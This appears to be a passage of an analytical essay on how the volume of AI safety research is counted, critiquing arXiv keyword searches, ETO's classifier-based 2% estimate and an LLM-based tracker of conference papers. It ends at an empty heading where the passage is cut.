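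Other terms match too many papers because they have several meanings. "Alignment" can mean giving an AI system the goals people intend, but also matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation, or lining up DNA sequences. In AI safety, "AI control" means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to get around the safeguards, but the phrase can also describe software that runs a chemical plant. The author lists "AI control" among the phrases that add noise, along with "dangerous capabilities", "value learning" and "model editing".

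If the number of matches from translation and biology stayed steady, the growth in safety papers on alignment would look smaller than it was, and if that number rose, the growth could look larger than it was.

Papers on "hallucination" are harder to classify than papers on DNA alignment, which are clearly not about AI safety. The author's query for truthfulness research found mostly papers on factual accuracy and on hallucination, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact. The author judged these to be ordinary language-processing research and left truthfulness out of the field-wide sum. Under a definition as broad as ETO's, a paper on a chatbot that invents drug doses could count as AI safety research, but someone concerned only with models that deceive people deliberately would exclude it. Better search terms can't settle that disagreement, because it is about the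 definition of AI safety.

The connotations of a word can also affect who uses it. The essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a researcher saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Its author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is a single anecdote, but if many researchers feel the same way, a search for "AI safety" alone will stop finding papers by people whose work hasn't changed.

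### Old directions under new names

Reward modelling means training a model to predict which behaviour people would prefer, so that its predictions can guide the training of another system. Papers in this direction continue to 2025 under the name RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The last entry for reward modelling in the dataset's timeline of notable events dates from 2017, so someone reading only the timeline could conclude that the direction died out.

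Even the wider query, with its four phrases, could easily miss early work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* founded the method in 2017, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applied it to the language model GPT-3 in 2022. Neither title contains any of the four phrases, so the search can find these papers only through their abstracts. Later authors had a standard abbreviation, so recall likely rose, and the 25 papers found for 2021 are probably an undercount.

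Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, including how an agent should reason about mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took it up in 2013, but the dataset contains hardly any arXiv papers on it from before 2024. The author's explanation is that the term is newer than the research.

The term is older than that, however. *Timeline of AI safety* records the launch of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum around 2014, so researchers had been using the phrase for about a decade before it became visible on arXiv. It may have appeared there late because many of them posted on forums or kept their work private, and those who did use arXiv named their specific problem, such as decision theory, in the abstract. The count is especially misleading because the direction appears to begin on arXiv in 2024, the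 same year that its main organisation, MIRI, moved from technical research to communications and policy.

Researchers also sometimes rename their field deliberately. Critch writes in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies* that he spent about five years promoting "AI x-safety" as a replacement for "long-term AI safety". The "x" stands for "existential", and he wanted to emphasise the size of the risk instead of how far away it might be. A search for the exact phrase "AI safety" would not match "AI x-safety", so if the new term had caught on, the search would have missed papers on the subject that interests many of the people counting them.

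### When a safety method becomes ordinary practice

RLHF is a way to train a model when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. For a language model, people first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce answers with higher scores. DPO uses the same kind of comparisons but no separate reward model.

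Papers matching the RLHF query increased about 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The dataset's author attributes this growth to RLHF and DPO becoming the standard way to adapt commercial language models and no longer being a safety topic, rather than to a boom in safety research.

There are still good reasons to count some of the later papers as safety research. Developers use RLHF to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong answers can cause the kind of unintended behaviour that safety researchers worry about. A 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues on how RLHF can lead models to mislead people would qualify under almost any definition of AI safety, and it is included in the *‘AI safety’ tag*, a bibliography on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen.

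But many papers use RLHF for other purposes, such as making training cheaper, improving a chatbot's style or raising its scores in mathematics. ETO's broad definition could cover nearly all of this work, but its rule that safety must be the main subject would exclude much of it. A paper's purpose seems a better guide than its method. A paper about training costs that would not count as safety research if it used ordinary fine-tuning should not count merely because it uses RLHF.

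The growth in safety papers on RLHF depends heavily on what share of each year's RLHF papers are safety research. Suppose all 25 papers in 2021 were. If half of the papers in 2025 were too, the number of safety papers on RLHF rose about 36-fold. If only a tenth were, it rose about sevenfold. These proportions are invented, and estimating the real ones would require reading a sample of papers from each year.

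The choice could also change the measured growth of the whole field. The RLHF count equals 7% of the combined total in 2021 but 47% in 2025. If the combined search includes the RLHF phrases, dropping them would remove up to 25 papers from 2021 and up to 1,777 from 2025. Removing the maximum in both years would cut the combined series' growth from nearly elevenfold to about sixfold. Growth would still be fast, but much of the original rise would have come from the spread of a training method.

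A search for the label "AI safety" has the reverse problem with methods like this. Once a method is routine, authors no longer need to present it as a response to a safety concern, so they may leave the word "safety" out of their abstracts. The search then misses their papers, including some about the method's dangers.

### The renaming of the safety institutes

Some of the best-known organisations with "AI safety" in their names have dropped the word "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, says that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, says that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the same work lost its "safety" label. But the announcement also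 introduced a new team on criminal misuse and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so more than the name probably changed.

In June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name that December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

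The American centre has since changed its name again. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The 2025 statement gave it the task of securing "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* changes this to "commercial SI systems" in an otherwise almost identical sentence.

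This is a nearly pure case of relabelling. A search for "AI governance" would miss a paper on "SI governance", and a search for "super intelligence" would return government documents about ordinary chatbots, although researchers normally use the term for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities. The order applies only to federal agencies, so the effect on arXiv will be small unless academics adopt the new term.

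The institutes' new names are very unlikely to have directly affected the arXiv counts, because the searches cover titles and abstracts, not authors' employers. The combined series rose 74% in 2025. But that search combines many phrases, so its count could keep rising even if authors moved from one phrase to another. Separate yearly counts for "AI safety" and "AI security" would show whether researchers are following the governments' change in terminology.

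The old label persists outside government. The Associated Press headline *Staff at the US center for AI safety* uses "safety" for an organisation that dropped the word more than a year earlier. The article also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. A fall in the count for that reason would reflect a real loss of published work, so not every decline that follows a renaming can be attributed to vocabulary.

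### Changes in arXiv itself

arXiv has changed a good deal over the years that the dataset covers. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's own account of a flood of papers in the past few years. Submissions have risen in every field, but most sharply in computer science. arXiv attributes part of the increase to language models, which make papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new research results.

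The dataset's author compares safety papers with arXiv as a whole only roughly, noting that the main AI categories contain hundreds of thousands of papers from 2015 to 2026, of which a few thousand describe themselves as being about AI safety or alignment. General growth could account for a substantial part of an elevenfold rise in four years, but probably not all of it. Language models could also inflate safety's share of all papers if they make surveys particularly easy to write and AI safety attracts more surveys than other subjects.

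Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before submission (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. The Decoder reports that authors must now supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

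The rule applied for only the last two months of 2025, so it can explain little of the slowdown in the combined series from 146% growth to 74%. Its main effect will be on the 2026 count. If, for example, 15% of the matching papers were reviews or position papers and the rule kept out half of them, the count would be 7.5% lower, or about 286 papers based on the 2025 total. Some of these would be counted a year or so later, after peer review.

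The effect will probably vary between directions. Governance could lose more papers than interpretability, because papers about policy more often argue for a position than report an experiment. A fall in governance papers in 2026 might therefore reflect the rule rather than a loss of interest. Removing reviews and position papers from every year would show whether the fall remains. Their titles often contain words such as "survey" or "position", so a keyword query would be a reasonable way to start identifying them.

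Authors might get around the rule by submitting reviews to stat.ML, one of the main machine-learning categories, which belongs to statistics rather than computer science. The Decoder says arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if they see similar waves of submissions.

The arXiv count can also change when researchers change where they publish. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) covered both arXiv preprints and articles on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, and found rapid growth on both from 2012 to 2022. If a researcher who used to publish only on the forum starts posting the same kind of work as preprints, the arXiv count rises although the amount of research stays the same. Better keywords cannot reveal this shift, but counting work on both sites and removing duplicates could.

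## A trained classifier: the estimate that safety is 2% of AI research

The claim that only 2% of AI research is about safety comes from ETO, a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO trained a classifier on articles its staff had labelled by hand, rather than searching for a list of phrases. It then ran the classifier on CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, which combines several databases and has records of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The count therefore covers more than arXiv papers and the proceedings of a few conferences.

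### The 2% figure and its spread

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, that the yearly number grew 315% over that period, and that safety made up 2% of all AI research. The following year, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, growth of 312%, and again a share of about 2%.

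ETO's *Research Almanac*, the online dashboard that supplies these figures, was last updated on 11 August 2026 and now covers 2019 to 2024. ETO credits the United States with 11,829 safety articles in that period (21% of the world total) and China with 6,772 (12%), which implies a world total of about 56,000. For AI research as a whole, it credits China with 459,932 articles (25%) and the United States with 261,681 (14%), which implies a total of about 1.85 million. Safety therefore makes up about 3% of AI research in the latest figures.

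Even the first 2% figure was closer to 2.5%. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, and 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that. The figure is also an average over six years in which the share was rising. AI articles grew 121% while safety articles grew 315%, so safety's share must have risen by a factor of about 1.9 (4.15 divided by 2.21). If both grew at steady rates, the share went from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. Someone who sees "2%" in two consecutive editions could easily conclude that the share had not changed.

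The press mostly repeated the average. Semafor, which reported the story first in April 2024, wrote that AI safety "accounts for only 2% of overall AI research" and that this raised questions about public and private priorities. It mentioned the broad definition and the judgement calls behind the number, but gave no margin of error. It also reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021. The writer commented that 30,000 safety papers sounded like a lot for such a young technology, so the same data made safety research look small as a share and large as a count.

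DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* put the figure in its headline and gave yearly counts of about 1,800 at the start of the period and over 7,000 at the end. OODA Loop's version of the claim changed the denominator, saying that safety made up "just 2% of all research". Taken literally, that can't be right. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) cites an estimate that AI accounts for roughly 3.8% of all scientific literature, so safety would have to be more than half of AI research.

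### How ETO built the classifier

ETO counts an article as AI safety research only if it passes two classifiers. The first identifies articles about AI, and the second identifies articles about AI safety from that group.

For the second classifier, CSET staff wrote a definition of safety research and collected articles that might meet it. ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus lists two main sources: articles that the first classifier had marked as AI, and recent work from conferences, workshops and repositories relevant to safety. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the same articles, and the two labels agreed in 75% of cases, so trained readers using the same written definition disagreed on about 64 articles.

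A few thousand labels is not many for training a classifier, so ETO used weak supervision. In this technique, people write simple rules, called labelling functions, instead of labelling every training example by hand. Each rule votes for a label or abstains. A hypothetical rule might vote "safety" for any abstract that contains "adversarial example", and another might vote "not safety" for any article in a crop science journal. Each rule is often wrong, but software can combine the votes into a rough label for every article. An ordinary classifier then trains on these labels.

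ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones and split the combined set into 15% for developing labelling rules (called labelling functions), 15% for testing and 70% for training. It kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time on the development articles, and ended up with 83. Of these, 69 matched words, text patterns or time intervals in an article's title, abstract, venue or year of publication. The other 14 depended on which of several groups of similarly worded articles it fell into. In total, 99% of the development articles received a label from at least one rule, with an average of about five labels per article, and 10.5% received conflicting labels.

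The final classifier is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted evidence from an article's features and turns the sum into a probability. Because it learned from the rough labels, it can pick up words that aren't in any of the rules, as long as they tend to occur alongside words that are. This is its main advantage over a keyword query, but it still partly depends on keywords, since most of the rules matched words and dates.

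On the validation articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, which give an F1 score of 76.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is normally the plain average of the F1 score for the safety articles and the F1 score for the remaining articles.

### Why the error rates do not apply to the whole literature

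ETO's own numbers suggest that these error rates can't validly be used to correct the 2%. The correction would be small. If 73.1% of flagged articles are really about safety, and they are 79.8% of all safety articles, then a flagged share of 2.5% would mean a true share of 2.5% × 0.731 / 0.798, or 2.3%.

The following is a reconstruction, because ETO gives neither the proportion of safety articles in the validation set nor the false-positive rate. If the macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean of the two classes, then the F1 score for the other articles must be 88.7%, since the mean of 76.3% and 88.7% is 82.5%. Only one mixture of safety and other articles fits all these figures. For every 1,000 validation articles, it looks like this:

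| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| Other articles | 91 | 600 | 691 |
| All articles | 338 | 662 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the validation articles were about safety. The classifier wrongly flagged 91 of the other 691 as safety articles, a false-positive rate of about 13%.

The classifier's false-positive rate can't be 13% across AI research as a whole. At that rate, it would have flagged over 150,000 of the 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, even if none were about safety. It flagged about 30,000, or about 2.5%, so the false-positive rate can't be much above that, even if every flagged article was a mistake.

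The gap probably arises from how ETO chose the articles. It deliberately gathered work that might be about safety, so the validation set probably contained many safety articles and many that fell just outside ETO's definition. That definition excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, for example, and research on using AI to prevent crime. Papers on these subjects share a lot of vocabulary with safety papers, so a classifier will often get them wrong. A typical AI article, on recognising plant diseases from photographs or translating speech, is much easier to reject.

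Choosing articles this way is sensible for building a classifier, because difficult cases help it learn where the boundary lies. A random sample of 2,806 AI articles would have contained only about 70 on safety if the true share was 2.5%. But the false-positive rate measured on the chosen articles overstates the rate in the literature as a whole, and the precision measured on them doesn't carry over either, because precision depends on how common the topic is.

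Recall concerns only safety articles, but it may still be unsafe to reuse because the safety articles in the set may be unusual too. Those from safety workshops probably use the standard terms, which would make them easier to find than a relevant article in an engineering journal. The classifier may also have only a title to go on when an English abstract is missing. According to ETO, 51% of the articles in the whole corpus have no available abstract, but ETO doesn't say how common this is among AI articles.

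Even if recall really is 79.8% everywhere, the true share depends heavily on a false-positive rate that is too small to notice in a validation set of this kind. With 2.5% of AI articles flagged, the possibilities include:

| False-positive rate among all AI articles | True share of safety articles | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 61% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 21% |

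The true share could therefore be anywhere from well under 1% to about 3% under ETO's definition, or higher if recall is lower than the validation figure. The conclusion that safety is a small minority of AI research seems sound. To tell whether the share is 1% or 3%, researchers would need error rates from a representative sample of the literature, which validating a classifier doesn't necessarily provide.

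The validation figures are also uncertain because they probably rest on a small sample. If ETO divided the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, about 420 were available for validation, including about 130 on safety. With numbers that small, chance alone could move precision or recall by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

The other is disagreement among the labellers. If safety articles made up 31% of the 256 that two people labelled, random labelling in that proportion would produce agreement 57% of the time. Agreement of 75% is clearly better than chance, but it leaves considerable room for error in the labels. Another reader might have agreed with the classifier on some of its apparent mistakes.

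### What could distort the growth rate

A constant error rate distorts the share and can also distort growth. If growth was steady between 2017 and 2022, there were about 130,000 AI articles and 2,200 flagged safety articles in 2017, and about 287,000 and 9,100 in 2022. The table shows how many of the flagged articles would be genuine under different hypothetical false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Genuine safety articles flagged, 2017 | Genuine safety articles flagged, 2022 | Growth factor |
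|---|---|---|---|
| 0% in both years | 2,200 | 9,100 | about 4 |
| 1% in both years | 900 | 6,300 | about 7 |
| 0.5% in 2017, 1.5% in 2022 | 1,500 | 4,900 | about 3 |

A steady false-positive rate makes measured growth too low, while a rising one makes it too high. Classifier errors could account for all of safety's gain on the rest of AI research only if the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points over the five years or recall nearly doubled. Either would be a big change, so safety research probably did grow faster than AI research as a whole. The 315% figure is much less certain, because ETO gives one set of error rates for all years and several features of the method could make those rates vary from year to year.

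ETO names publication year as one of the heuristics behind the labelling functions. If safety research was rarer in 2012 than in 2022, the year helps classify an individual article with an ambiguous abstract, but using it in a count meant to measure growth partly assumes the result. A rule that counts against older articles lowers recall in the early years. The classifier can learn this bias even if it never sees a date, because words typical of older articles will appear more often with the label "not safety".

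Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety articles doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 and that such a rule reduced recall from 80% to 60% in the earlier year but left it at 80% in the later one. The classifier would find 600 articles and then 1,600, an increase of 167% instead of 100%. The actual effect could be much smaller, since ETO doesn't say how many of the 69 rules used dates or how much weight they had. Retraining the classifier without those rules and comparing the two trends would show how large the effect is.

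The classifier dates from 2023, but the Almanac now applies it to articles up to the end of 2024. ETO added AI safety to the corpus in May 2023, when it launched the Almanac, and published its definition in June. It mentions no labelling of safety articles since then. Few of the labelled articles can have been about jailbreaks of commercial chatbots or sparse autoencoders trained on language models, which were then very new, so the classifier may miss later work on such subjects.

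Newer articles could also add false positives. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, an increase of 886%. Many of them discuss bias, robustness or alignment with users' instructions but mainly aim to improve a model's performance. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would add about 6,500 articles, mostly from the last two years, to a total of 56,000. Missed safety work and wrongly flagged language-model work bias the trend in opposite directions, and ETO has published nothing that shows which effect is larger.

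CSET's researchers have met this problem before, in their work on AI in general. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested a list of 100 keywords and patterns they had written in 2019. It performed best on articles from 2019, with an F1 score of 61%, and steadily worse on each earlier year. Trained classifiers also did worse on earlier years, but Dunham and colleagues attribute this largely to having fewer early articles to train on. For work on trends, they recommend comparing a single model with separate models for each period. That comparison for AI safety would help show how much of the 315% depends on using one classifier for every year.

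CSET has since tried another approach for some topics. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash written instructions to summarise each article and then classify the summary. It reports a precision of 88% and a recall of 100% for research on developing large language models. This approach needs far fewer hand labels, so it is easier to revise when the vocabulary changes. ETO still uses the 2023 classifier for AI safety.

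Databases take time to add new articles, and ETO warns that data for the two most recent years may be materially incomplete. This makes growth look slower at first, and totals rise later as articles are added, so totals from different editions are not comparable.

The two blog posts illustrate this. The second dropped 2017 and added 2023, and the safety total rose from 30,000 to 45,000 articles. One shouldn't read this as 50% growth in a year, because the rise is partly a change in the corpus. If the counts for the years in between had stayed the same, 2023 would have had about 17,000 safety articles, more than twice DailyAI's figure for 2022. That is not impossible, since ETO reported an especially big jump in 2023. But 45,000 articles would round to 2% of AI research only if there were at least 1.8 million AI articles, up from 1.2 million in the previous edition. A single year can't plausibly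 account for the extra 600,000, since the whole of 2022 probably had fewer than 300,000. Unless ETO rounded the share down, it must have added many articles to the earlier years as well.

ETO also dates an article by the earliest year in any of its sources. This avoids counting a preprint and its journal version separately, but it moves a paper to an earlier year if its authors first post it on arXiv. As more researchers post preprints, some work is counted a year earlier than it once would have been. The effect is probably small, because each paper usually moves by only a year or so.

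Earlier versions of the corpus covered Chinese journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China can no longer get the data. This can affect the Almanac's counts even though it includes only articles with an English title or abstract, because many articles in Chinese journals have both. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) applied the AI classifier to an earlier version of the corpus, and 19% of the articles it found also had a title or abstract in Chinese.

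Losing these articles would tend to raise safety's share. On the Almanac's latest figures, safety is about 1.5% of AI articles with Chinese authors and 4.5% of those with American authors, so losing Chinese articles removes a larger share of AI research than of safety research. If the losses affect recent years more than earlier ones, safety's share will also appear to rise faster than it did.

In 2025, CSET rebuilt its system for matching authors to institutions and removed the Web of Science from the corpus, which reduced the number of publications by about 7%. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says that the losses were fairly uniform across regions and fields and had no notable effect on aggregate figures. If so, the losses should have had little effect on the worldwide trend.

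The effect on individual countries is larger. In the edition for 2018 to 2023, 30% of 45,000 safety articles had American authors, or about 13,500. The edition for 2019 to 2024 has only 11,829. The count should have risen, because the newer edition replaced 2018 with 2024 and ETO reports that American output grew 66% from 2019 to 2024. ETO did warn that corrected affiliations would lower some figures. The American share of safety articles has fallen from 40% to 30% to 21% over the three editions. Some of that fall may be real, since ETO reports growth from 2019 to 2024 of 365% for China and 1,481% for India, but the editions are too different to measure it by comparing them.

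### How ETO decides what counts as AI research

The total number of AI articles, which is the denominator of the 2%, is also an estimate. Nobody has a list of all AI articles, so CSET trained the first classifier on papers from arXiv, where authors choose subject categories and volunteer editors check them. CSET labeled a paper as AI if it was in at least one of the categories for artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems or robotics, and as not AI otherwise. ETO then adds any article that separate classifiers have marked as computer vision, language processing or robotics.

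The classifier lets the definition of AI change with the field, because it reflects what researchers themselves call AI at the time. On arXiv papers not used to train it, it has a precision of 89% and a recall of 87%. But most of the corpus never appeared on arXiv, and Schoeberl and colleagues say they can't calculate precision or recall for those papers, because there are no correct labels to compare against.

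Instead, they compared four ways of finding AI research: a keyword query, the arXiv-trained classifier, a system that compares each article's wording with descriptions of research fields, and a method that groups articles by their citations. Each method found between 1.7 and 2.7 million AI articles published since 2010. Together they found about 5 million different articles, but all four agreed on only about 595,000. Dividing the same number of safety articles by the smallest total instead of the largest would make safety's share more than 1.5 times as large.

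Conference papers provide a partial check that doesn't rely on arXiv's labels, because nearly every paper at a leading AI conference should count as AI. Schoeberl and colleagues found that the classifier recognised 81% of the papers from 13 such conferences. Toney-Wails and colleagues later tested it on a smaller set from the same conferences and found 73%. The rate ranged from 93% at EMNLP (language processing) to 21% at both SIGIR (information retrieval) and WWW (the web). Some of the apparent misses are reasonable. For example, the classifier rejected a WWW paper about the Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, and few people would call that paper AI research. It is harder to justify rejecting 32% of the papers at IJCAI, one of the main general AI conferences.

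The AI classifier affects the numerator as well, because ETO runs the safety classifier only on articles that the AI classifier accepts. If the AI classifier recognises 73% of relevant articles and the safety classifier then recognises 79.8% of those, the two together find about 58%. The AI classifier could miss a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles in general. Papers on governance often appear on arXiv under computers and society, and papers on attacks under cryptography and security. Neither category is on the list of AI categories, so a paper filed only there was an example of "not AI" during training. If a new kind of safety work tends to appear in such categories, the count may miss most of it.

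The training papers are also unevenly spread over time, with 80% of the AI papers dating from 2018 or later. The classifier may therefore identify recent AI research more reliably than older research, which would exaggerate growth in both AI and AI safety research. These errors would partly cancel in safety's share of AI research, so the share is probably less affected than the count of safety papers.

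Even with a perfect classifier, safety's share would depend on which AI articles are included in the total. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, about 10% of the AI total. Many of them probably apply existing methods to medical data. Someone studying how people who develop AI divide their attention might leave them out, which would raise safety's share from 3.0% to about 3.4% if few of them are also safety articles. Leaving out other applications would raise it further.

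### ETO's reply

ETO anticipated much of this criticism. It calls its safety numbers "inherently imprecise" and says that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that other methods could give different results. When it compared American and European authorship of highly cited safety articles across two editions, it cautioned that the change between them might not be meaningful because its numbers were "fuzzy estimates".

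ETO also made its definition of safety broad on purpose, so the 2% can't be used as the share of research on, say, the long-term dangers of very capable systems. That share would presumably be smaller.

These caveats are a good answer to the charge that ETO claimed too much, but ETO doesn't say how far off the estimates might be. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a free dataset, updated monthly, with the classifier's label for individual articles in OpenAlex. To check the estimates, anyone can sample flagged and unflagged articles from each year and read them. The safety label is blank for articles that the first classifier did not mark as AI, so a full check would also have to include some of those.

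## A language model that reads every conference abstract

ETO needed 2,806 hand-labelled articles and 83 rules to train its classifier. A large language model can do similar sorting from written instructions alone. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a 2026 dataset, uses one to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026. The results appeared in a forum post, without peer review. The 266% rise in safety papers from 2023 to 2024 comes from the tracker's yearly totals.

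### The Tracker's method and results

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reads each paper's title and abstract and assigns the paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It also writes out its reasoning. The safety class centres on misalignment and the most capable models. Papers in this class then get one of 17 subdomains and a score on a 7-point scale for how central safety is to them.

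| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. Accepted papers of every kind more than quadrupled over the same period, so safety's share rose 25-fold.

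Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness 298 and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) 286. Each paper has only one subdomain, so the counts for all subdomains add up to the total, unlike the overlapping counts for the arXiv research directions. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, research on scheming and deception, and monitoring started with almost no papers.

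### What changes when a model reads for meaning

A language model processes the whole abstract, so unlike a keyword query, it can use the context around each term. It can distinguish the alignment of DNA sequences from the alignment of a chatbot, and it can identify a safety paper that uses none of the usual terms.

The abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that founded RLHF, doesn't contain "safety", "alignment", "RLHF" or "reward model". It describes communicating complex goals to a system, learning those goals from people's preferences and reducing the human effort that oversight takes. Anyone who understands this description can see how the paper relates to safety. If a later paper describes the same work with today's abbreviations, a model that reads for meaning should usually give it the same label. The model's recall should therefore change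 less over time than a keyword query's.

This advantage depends on letting the model see every paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a hybrid method that starts with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords chosen by hand. A language model then decides which of the papers that match at least one keyword belong. It can remove false matches but can't recover papers that the keywords missed. The method kept 6,442 papers and used the keywords again to separate safety from ethics, scoring each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety keywords. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones, though changing one word in a paper could move it from pure to mixed.

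A model that reads every abstract may still misclassify some of them. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of real classification tasks, includes one that closely resembles the Tracker's, which is to decide whether a work is research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. The labels came from a hand-built database. With only the instructions, GPT-3, then a leading language model, had a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.362, compared with 0.344 for always choosing the more common label. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 0.656, slightly better than the 0.609 of paid crowdworkers, whose answers were decided by a vote among five people. Alex and colleagues attribute this to the expertise the task requires.

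DeepSeek V4 Flash is much newer than GPT-3 and very probably better at this, but its error rate on the Tracker's task is unknown. The RAFT task has 1,639 labelled test items, all from before 2022, which could help test the Tracker's prompt on older papers. The labels would need to be used with care, because RAFT's definition of safety research differs from the Tracker's and some of the negative items are very easy, such as a review of electronic media and children's sleep. Other items are hard even for people. The labellers counted a paper on testing defences against adversarial attacks as safety research, but not one on adversarial attacks against reinforcement-learning systems, although neither abstract mentions transformative AI.

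### How wording still affects the count

A model that is given only the title and abstract depends on how authors present their work. Suppose two groups each halve the computing time needed to train a model on human preferences. One writes that its method saves computing time, and the other writes that it makes alignment more scalable. The second paper is more likely to be classified as safety research, although the work is the same. If authors increasingly present their papers this way, the count of safety papers will rise even if the research does not change. Recognising more synonyms would not prevent this, because the second abstract does claim a safety purpose.

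The Tracker's 7-point score offers a partial test for relabelling, which would be a likely explanation if most of the growth came from papers in which safety is peripheral. But the score comes from the same model and abstracts, so a paper whose abstract convincingly overstates its focus on safety would still score high.

Alignment training is probably the subdomain most exposed to this problem, since RLHF has become an ordinary way to train language models. But it can't account for most of the rise. The Tracker counted 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, or 0.9% of accepted papers, and 2,113 from 2024 to 2026, or 6.4%. Even if all 457 alignment-training papers came from the later period and none were really about safety, removing them would leave that period's share at 5.0%.

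#### Today's rubric applied to old papers

The Tracker applies one set of instructions to every year, which avoids using a longer keyword list for only the newest papers. But its makers wrote those instructions in 2026, and they describe safety research as it looks now. The safety class has "frontier" in its name, a recent term for the most capable models. A 2019 paper might study a simple simulated agent that finds a way to score points without doing its task, and a 2026 paper might study the same behaviour in a commercial language model. The Tracker's model could easily classify the newer paper as safety and the older one as general capabilities, because a small simulated agent doesn't resemble a frontier model.

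The list of subdomains shows the same influence. In 2020, Juric and colleagues divided the field into topics that included safe exploration, reward hacking, distributional shift and interruptibility. None of these is among the Tracker's 17 subdomains, which include scheming and deception, model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) and AI welfare. The missing labels don't necessarily exclude papers, because the model chooses a subdomain only after it has accepted a paper as safety research. But given this list, it is unsurprising that the newer subdomains start near zero. A count based on the 2020 topics might show several of them shrinking.

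Hindsight can have the opposite effect, raising recall in the early years. A language model has probably seen many of the older papers during training, along with years of discussion about them, so it may recognise an early paper as safety research because of what the work led to, even if the abstract gives little sign of it. This would mostly affect famous papers. Low recall in the early years still seems more likely than high recall, but only a check of old papers could settle it.

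#### Revising the prompt

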